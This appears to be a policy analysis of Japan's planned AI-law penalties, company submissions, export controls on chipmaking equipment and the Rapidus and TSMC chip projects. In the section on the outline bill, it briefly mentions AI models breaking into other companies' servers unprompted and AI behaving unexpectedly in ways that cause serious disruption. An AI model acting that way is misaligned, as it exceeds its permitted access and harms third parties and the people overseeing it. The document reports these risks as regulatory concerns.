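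Officials presented a first draft on 11 November. They divided AI by capability and type of risk, and proposed binding law only for specific risks from models above a certain capability. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.

The group's fuller draft followed on 18 November. The risks it selected were misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, and unexpected behaviour by AI that causes serious disruption. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of the draft, a new law would contain five elements:

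- a duty on providers to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the state to demand reports
- state powers to recommend safety measures and then to order them
- penalties for breaching the reporting duties or an order
- a larger role for AISI

The working group called these penalties "indirect". A provider would face them only for failing to report or for defying the state, not simply for having weak safeguards. The group considered it inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and wrote that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting both.

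Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. A company that merely builds another firm's model into its own product would probably have lighter duties, since that firm is better placed to make the model safe. The group also considered exempting specialised systems whose design leaves little risk.

The working group justified the change partly on the grounds that some businesses had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. The government could do little about such refusals. The group did not name the businesses or the inquiries, so it is unclear whether a frontier developer withheld safety information or a smaller company ignored a questionnaire.

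### The outline bill and its penalties

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill on these lines. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) relayed a Kyodo report that providers would have to make their models refuse questions on topics such as attack methods and making biological weapons, and prevent them from breaking into other companies' servers unprompted. People who only use AI would not face these penalties.

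The size of the penalties is unconfirmed. Faisal (2026) reported in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that companies that disobey orders could be fined up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and individuals could face up to a year in prison. Neither Jiji's report nor the relayed Kyodo report gives a figure, and the working group's draft of 18 November set none. Faisal also reported that officials could inspect companies' premises, penalise false reports and publicly name companies that ignored recommendations or orders.

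In early December 2026 the proposal was still an outline. Faisal expects the government to submit a final bill to parliament in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in mid-January. The Act will have no penalties until parliament passes a bill and it takes effect.

### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 11 November. The Cabinet Office has not published the submissions from Sakana and OpenAI. Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises the submissions from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions. These three companies disagreed mainly about how much the law should require.

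Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models, who would be legally required to report serious incidents and publish risk reports every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima Process towards companies' legal reporting duties.

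This last proposal would give the Hiroshima reports a legal function, which they now lack. Its value would depend on what Japan accepted as a report. A filing that mostly linked to a company's website, as Anthropic's did in 2025, would give the government little information that was not already public. The reports would be easier to trust if Japan specified their content and could penalise false statements.

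Google advised against "rigid" regulation of frontier AI and opposed any duties that a provider must meet before releasing a model. It wanted incident reporting to match existing rules for cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also asked that safety standards apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it lets others download its models. Google's approach would avoid delaying releases for Japanese users, but the state would often learn of a danger only after it had caused harm.

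SB Intuitions, SoftBank's model developer, wanted the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. Its main concern was that, if the rules did not apply to services run from abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear costs that their foreign competitors did not.

The draft of 18 November reflects many of these requests. The working group promised to align Japan's rules with those abroad, avoid duplicate reporting, protect confidential information and cover foreign services. The group did not grant Google's request to limit reporting to actual harm, because it wanted the state to be able to collect information even when serious harm was only likely.

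### Comparison with the EU and California

The working group's papers compare Japan's position with laws in the EU and in American states, including California. Those laws identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

| | Japan's outline | EU AI Act | California and similar state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Threshold undecided; depends on capability and use in Japan | General-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk | Foundation models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
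| Maximum fine | 100 million yen (about $628,000), unconfirmed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million |
| What leads to a fine | Failing to report or defying an order | Breaking the rules | Breaking the rules |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. Japan has reasons to avoid a computing threshold. The panel observed in 2025 that developers were already building capable models without great scale, and members of the working group expected computing requirements to keep falling. A capability test would match the danger more closely, but a company could find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied. Somebody would also have to do the testing. Faisal reported that AISI would assess models' performance and safeguards, a large change for an institute that now depends on developers' consent.

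The reported maximum fine is small enough that a frontier developer could easily pay it. For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, nearly 500 times the reported Japanese maximum. Public naming might matter more than the fine to a company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries, and the risk of prison might matter more to its managers in Tokyo.

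### An example: a foreign model and a cyberattack

Suppose criminals use an American company's chatbot, popular in Japan, to write the code for an attack that shuts down a hospital in Osaka.

Under present law, the police can pursue the attackers for creating a virus and for unauthorised access. The government can also examine the case under Article 16, because people have suffered harm. It can ask the American company how the attackers got past its safeguards and whether others are doing the same, and it can advise the company to strengthen them. The company has at most a general duty to cooperate. If it declines to answer, it faces no penalty, and the Japanese government has to rely on persuasion, the company's wish for good relations, or help from the US government.

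Under the outline, if the company's model was capable enough and had enough users in Japan, the company would have to make it refuse such requests even before the attack. After the attack, the company would have to report the harm, and the state could demand more information and penalise it for refusing. If officials found the safeguards inadequate, they would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, they could order it to act, and it would face a penalty if it disobeyed. A company that fixed the problem when asked would not be penalised for having had poor safeguards at the time of the attack.

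The main practical benefit to the government would be information. At present it may not learn which weakness the attackers used, in which case it could not warn other hospitals. This power would be hardest to enforce against a developer that serves Japanese users entirely from abroad, and members of the working group worried that domestic companies would then bear most of the burden.

The example is harder to deal with if the attackers download a model and run it on their own computers, because no company is providing them with a service and an order to the original developer cannot change their copy. Members raised the problem of downloadable models whose developer is unknown, but the working group's draft concentrates on providers of AI services.

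### Looser rules for using AI

While it prepares these penalties, the government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to widen the use of AI, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*. Its Regulatory Reform Promotion Council has begun to discuss rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The government has also promoted AI by using it. The law firm Hogan Lovells described plans to offer the government's own generative AI platform, Gennai, to more than 100,000 officials from about May 2026.

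These policies are compatible because a rule requiring a human in a vehicle affects ordinary use, while the proposed duties concern a few models that could cause exceptional harm. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office who opened the working group's first meeting, told members that the debate could no longer be a simple choice between more regulation and less.

### Attracting developers and losing authority

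The government wanted to use a light law to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It also wanted to build a legal system that would be, in the words of the Cabinet Office's overview, a model for the world.

There is little evidence that the Act has attracted developers. Anthropic opened its Tokyo office in October 2025, a month after the Act came fully into force, but a company may open an office simply because it has customers there. Japan had no AI law in 2023, yet it ranked only twelfth for private AI investment that year, according to the government's own figures. Light regulation may help a little, but it did not make up for Japan's shortages of capital, computing power and talent.

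The claim that the Act is a model for other countries has more support, though not much. The LDP wrote that other countries consult the Act, which is some evidence of interest but doesn't show that they are copying it. A country that copied the Act now would adopt a version that Japan itself considers insufficient for the most capable models. If parliament passes the bill, Japan may have a better example to offer, with promotion and existing law for most AI and enforceable duties for a narrow group of dangerous systems.

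The criticism that the Act left the state without authority is stronger, because the government's own working group has recorded refusals to cooperate. Defenders can reply that the 2025 panel accepted binding rules where voluntary effort fails, and that parliament included a review clause for this purpose. In their view, the government tried the lighter tool first and changed course within 18 months. That is quick for legislation but slow compared with the pace of model development, and Japan will enter 2027 still unable to require a developer to explain an attack.

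The working group also cited the laws of the EU and California among its reasons for acting, and asked that Japan's rules be compatible with them. Japan wants other countries to adopt its approach, but it is now adapting its rules for the most capable models to laws already passed elsewhere.

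## Manufacturing: equipment export controls and Rapidus

Japan could gain influence over AI by restricting exports of the equipment and materials others need to make chips, or by selling chips made in Japan. It already restricts such exports, mostly in step with the United States. It does not yet make advanced AI chips, and its attempt to do so depends on Rapidus, which has not started commercial production.

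### How the export controls work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese chipmakers could still buy many of the machines they needed from Japan and the Netherlands, so Washington pressed both governments to join the restrictions. They agreed in outline in January 2023. Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced its list of 23 types of equipment that March, and exporters have needed licences for them since 23 July 2023.

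| Step in chipmaking | Types of equipment on METI's list |
|---|---|
| Deposition (laying thin films on the wafer) | 11 |
| Lithography (printing the circuit pattern) | 4 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Etching (cutting the pattern into the film) | 3 |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 |
| Inspection | 1 |

Exporters must tell METI who the customer is and how it will use the machine. For 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, they can get a general licence that covers many shipments. Exports to other destinations, including China, need individual approval from METI, so sales to Chinese customers are restricted but not banned.

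The list names no target country. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the industry minister, said that Japan had no particular country in mind and wanted to prevent military use of its technology. Not naming a country makes the controls easier to defend as ordinary security policy and gives Beijing weaker grounds for a formal complaint. In practice, the licensing rules affect China most, because it is by far the largest customer that does not qualify for the easier procedure.

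The controls are narrow. They cover equipment for advanced chips, so Chinese companies kept buying Japanese machines for older generations of chips in large quantities. In early 2024, about half of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports went to China. The list also consists mainly of machines, although Japan's highest market shares, by the LDP's figures, are in materials such as photoresist and speciality gases.

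### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

METI extended its export controls in 2024 to cover technology for the newest type of transistor and certain electron microscopes used to analyse chips. That year American officials asked Japan and the Netherlands to limit the servicing of machines already installed in China. They also considered applying American law directly to foreign equipment that contains American technology. When the Commerce Department extended its rules this way in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. Japan's cooperation thus had a real but defensive benefit, since it helped Japan keep control over its own exporters.

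China can also withhold supplies. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and opened an anti-dumping investigation into dichlorosilane, a chipmaking gas that Japan sells. The 2026 measures followed Takaichi's statement on Taiwan, so they were not simply a reply to the equipment controls, but they show that China can harm the industry that gives Japan its leverage.

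The Japanese government has tried to reduce its exposure. METI's February 2026 briefing on semiconductor policy lists subsidies for recycling neon and yellow phosphorus and for stockpiling helium, all of which chipmakers or their suppliers need. In the longer term, Chinese customers could stop needing Japanese machines. In an April 2026 briefing on Rapidus and chip strategy, METI named a shrinking Chinese market, caused by more competitive Chinese companies, as a risk to investment. Export controls may speed this up by giving Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from local suppliers even when their machines are worse.

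Japan is not publicly known to have used the 2023 controls to obtain anything for itself, on AI or anything else. The clearest case of Japan using chip supplies independently of the United States is still its 2019 restriction on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which it imposed during a dispute over wartime forced labour but justified on security grounds. The episode suggests that Japan can act alone, but South Korea's response gives it a reason to hesitate.

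### Rapidus and its 2nm technology

Japan is much weaker at making chips than at supplying chipmakers. Its share of world chip sales has fallen from about 50% at its peak to under 10%, according to METI. Rapidus is the government's attempt to return Japan to making the most advanced chips. Eight companies founded it in 2022: Toyota, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, Denso, Kioxia and MUFG Bank. RIETI's *Japan's ambitious semiconductor plan* reports that when Rapidus began, Japan could make logic chips only at 40nm, several generations behind the 2nm chips the company wants to sell.

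Rapidus's process is based on 2nm technology that IBM announced in 2021 and agreed in December 2022 to work on with Rapidus. More than 150 Rapidus engineers then went to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn the process, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* by Tom's Hardware. The design uses "gate-all-around" transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. This controls the current better than older designs, in which the gate covers only three sides.

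Rapidus's only plant is in Chitose, Hokkaido. It received its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in December 2024. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. In July 2025 Rapidus announced that it had made working 2nm transistors at the plant. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many functional chips the company had produced, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). The prototype showed that Rapidus could transfer the basic technology to Japan, but not that it could make complete processors at a price customers would pay.

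Rapidus's success depends largely on yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. The company has published no yield figure. It plans to process wafers one at a time throughout the front end of production, whereas larger foundries handle some steps in batches. This should give engineers data on every wafer and let them correct faults sooner. It should also speed up delivery of small orders, the company's main selling point.

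Rapidus plans to start with 6,000 wafers a month in the second half of fiscal 2027 and reach about 25,000 a month over the following year, according to DIGITIMES. The increase matters for cost because a plant running well below capacity spreads its fixed expenses over fewer chips.

### State ownership and the veto

The government bought 100 billion yen of Rapidus shares in February 2026 and another 150 billion yen in June. It is the largest shareholder, but most of its shares carry no votes in normal times, so it holds about 11.5% of the voting power. METI explained in the outline of Rapidus's business plan that it wanted the company to make quick decisions and did not want politics to put off customers or investors.

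The government also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions such as dissolving Rapidus or changing its articles of incorporation. It can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, if its leading managers are unable to work for a long period, or if serious misconduct comes to light, but only if talks with the company fail to fix the problem.

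Reports differ on how much control this would give the state. Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026) put the maximum at 40% of votes in February, while Tom's Hardware put it at roughly 60% in July. The June share purchase explains most of the difference. The state supplied 37% of the money in February's funding round, but by June it had supplied 59% of the company's total capital (250 billion of roughly 425 billion yen).

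These powers let Tokyo stop Rapidus from coming under unfriendly control, but they give it less freedom to decide whom Rapidus supplies. The United States already restricts which Chinese customers TSMC may serve, on the grounds that TSMC's plants use American technology. It could do the same to Rapidus, whose manufacturing process comes from IBM.

### What the public has paid

Press reports give several totals for public support, and most of them are compatible.

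| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1.72 trillion yen | Support earmarked by July 2025 |
| 2.35 trillion yen | The same support plus 631.5 billion yen in research funding for fiscal 2026 |
| 2.45 trillion yen | The above plus the shares bought in February 2026 |
| 2.6 trillion yen | The above plus the shares bought in June 2026 |
| 2.9 trillion yen | The above plus about 300 billion yen planned for fiscal 2027 |

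The first figure comes from Taipei Times (2025) and the third from Jiji Press's *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) describes the later share purchase and the money planned for fiscal 2027.

Rapidus expects to need over 7 trillion yen in total, according to METI's outline, with over 4 trillion yen for the 2nm generation and at least 3 trillion yen for the 1.4nm generation that follows. The state's planned 2.9 trillion yen would cover about 40% of this. Rapidus hopes to raise 1 trillion yen in private equity and more than 2 trillion yen in private loans. The state would guarantee some of these loans, so taxpayers would also bear part of the risk of default.

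Even if Rapidus meets these funding targets, it will need more than a trillion yen from sales or further public support. Private investors have so far supplied about 175 billion yen, roughly a sixth of the equity target. The 32 companies that invested in February put in more than the government had expected, which suggests some confidence. But many large Japanese companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and buying shares does not commit them to ordering chips.

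### The search for customers

By April 2026 Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies and had got as far as rough price estimates with about ten, according to METI's progress report on Rapidus (2026). Koike said most were foreign and wanted chips for AI, high-performance computing or robots. A year earlier he had said Rapidus was in talks with Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as Reuters relayed in *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips*.

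No company had signed a volume order with Rapidus by July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Koike had predicted customers would begin making announcements in the second half of the year, but the reports of Rapidus's troubles in November and early December mention no such order. Rapidus has design partnerships, including one with the American chip designer Tenstorrent, and it planned to make test chips to customers' designs by late 2026, according to TrendForce. A test chip lets a customer judge the process before committing to buy thousands of wafers.

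Fujitsu may have Rapidus make a 1.4nm processor around 2029, but it needed a 2nm chip for its next server processor before Rapidus could supply one, and was able to get it elsewhere. Broadcom began shipping that chip in February 2026, well over a year before Rapidus was due to begin production.

METI expects the market for 2nm chips to have room for another supplier. Its outline includes Rapidus's own 2025 estimate that world supply will fall 10% to 30% short of demand in fiscal 2030. Demand for AI chips has grown quickly since then, but competitors are expanding too. METI's April briefing cites press reports that TSMC might build three more 2nm plants in Taiwan with a combined capacity of 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and that Samsung's Texas plant could produce more than 50,000.

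### Memory cells and the delay to AI chips

On 10 November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Rapidus had not yet made working SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. The company needed it by summer to stay on schedule and was at least months behind, according to AiSeek's summary of the coverage, *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026).

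SRAM is a harder test for Rapidus than the transistors of July 2025. Each cell normally uses six transistors to store one bit, and they must match closely or the cell loses its data. An advanced logic chip contains hundreds of millions of these cells (East Money, 2026). A foundry must be able to make them reliably to produce modern processors.

Rapidus replied that it was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its research details were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). It neither confirmed nor denied the account of the memory cells. Outsiders cannot easily check that account because METI also withholds technical details to protect the company's competitive position. The ministry's outside reviewers had approved Rapidus's progress before the summer deadline, so their approval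 does not show whether Bloomberg's report is correct.

On 3 December Nikkei reported that Rapidus would delay its high-performance chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later, but keep the original date for car and robot chips, the second half of fiscal 2027. The delay is partly due to the process design kits, the technical files customers need before they can design a chip for a particular factory. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Rapidus expects to deliver the standard kit as early as the start of 2027, but the high-performance kit only around 2028.

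Rapidus confirmed the delay to Reuters the same day. Its spokesperson said that AI was advancing quickly and that potential customers were asking for more demanding specifications, according to Phoenix Technology (2026), a Chinese-language outlet that relayed the Reuters report. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Nikkei also found that Rapidus was struggling with the techniques needed for stable production and that its memory cells were improving slowly, according to a Chinese-language article in Global Times (2026).

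The delay reverses the order of Rapidus's business plan, which was to supply AI data centres first and cars and robots later. Standard chips will probably sell in small volumes at first, so the company will also wait longer for the revenue it expected. Nikkei expects this to make it harder for Rapidus to reach positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and list its shares in fiscal 2031.

Political support for Rapidus looks secure for now. In December 2024 Daishiro Yamagiwa, who chaired the LDP's semiconductor group, told The Japan Times (2024) that if mass production slipped from 2027 to 2028, "that won't matter to us". A delay may matter to customers, because TSMC began volume production at 2nm in late 2025 and was making 2nm chips steadily for Apple by summer 2026. Rapidus's AI chips will arrive in April 2028 at the earliest, more than two years after TSMC's start, and TSMC plans to be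 producing improved versions of its 1.4nm generation in 2029.

### What 6,000 wafers could produce

A simple calculation shows what Rapidus might contribute to AI. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for about 64 chips of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size that current machines can print. If half of them work, the output is:

6,000 wafers × 64 chips × 50% = 192,000 large AI chips a month

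Nvidia puts two chips of about this size in each Rubin processor, so Noetra's planned cluster of 27,500 processors would need 55,000 chips, or about nine days of output at Rapidus's opening capacity. Even that capacity would be large compared with the needs of Japan's own AI projects. At 25,000 wafers a month, Rapidus could make 800,000 chips a month.

It would be much smaller compared with the world market, since TSMC's possible new plants in Taiwan alone would have at least seven times as much capacity. The yield is also an assumption, and it is generous for a new foundry because large chips are more likely than small ones to contain defects. At a 10% yield, the monthly output would be 38,400 chips. Under the new schedule, Rapidus will use its first wafers for standard chips, so its initial output of large AI chips will be close to zero.

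The Rapidus factory would still leave Japan dependent on foreign suppliers. It would need chip designs, and American companies own the most sought-after ones. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Rapidus does not plan to begin mass production of packaging until fiscal 2028.

### The case for Rapidus and the case against it

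The best argument for Rapidus is that it could insure against a loss of chips from Taiwan. TSMC makes the overwhelming majority of the world's advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and a war or blockade there could cut off supplies. A working factory in Hokkaido would then be worth far more than its ordinary profits suggest. It would have to be built before the crisis, because the equipment and skills take years to assemble. Koike has said that tension between the United States and China is leading companies to ask for another supplier.

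Supporters also see a place for a foundry that serves small customers quickly. TSMC's largest clients order in huge volumes, so a start-up with an unusual AI chip may wait a long time. JEITA, the electronics industry association, praised the government in its *Semiconductor Strategy* (2026) for acting quickly and with enough money, first to attract TSMC to Japan and then to back Rapidus. JEITA's members stand to gain from these policies, but Rapidus did move quickly, going from breaking ground to a working 2nm transistor in under two years.

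However, Rapidus is useful as insurance only if its factory works, and 2.9 trillion yen is a high price for an unproven safeguard. Customers can also protect themselves by using the plants that TSMC is building in Arizona and Samsung in Texas. Rapidus has a single site, so one serious accident could stop all its production. RIETI also warns that Japan lacks engineers with the necessary skills. A market for fast, small orders may exist but be too small to fill 25,000 wafers a month, and Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital considers finding enough orders to be Rapidus's main problem.

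### TSMC's plants in Kumamoto

The government is also subsidizing a safer option, TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. The first plant began shipping chips in December 2024. It makes older types of chip, from 28nm to 12nm, mainly for cars and industry, and has a planned capacity of 55,000 wafers a month. The state promised up to 476 billion yen for this plant and up to 732 billion yen for a second, which together come to about two-fifths of the public money planned for Rapidus.

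METI's February briefing still listed TSMC's second Kumamoto plant as 6nm, with shipments from late 2027, but TSMC has since upgraded the plan to 3nm, with production around 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC has already mastered the 3nm process and uses it to make Nvidia's Rubin processors, so the plant may be able to make advanced AI chips at about the same time as Rapidus, or sooner.

But TSMC will decide which customers the plant serves, and it may keep the most valuable AI orders in Taiwan. Japan would gain jobs, skills and a domestic source of supply, but less control than its veto gives it at Rapidus. The Kumamoto plants are still a better way for Japan to obtain chips soon, and the Rapidus factory may not succeed.
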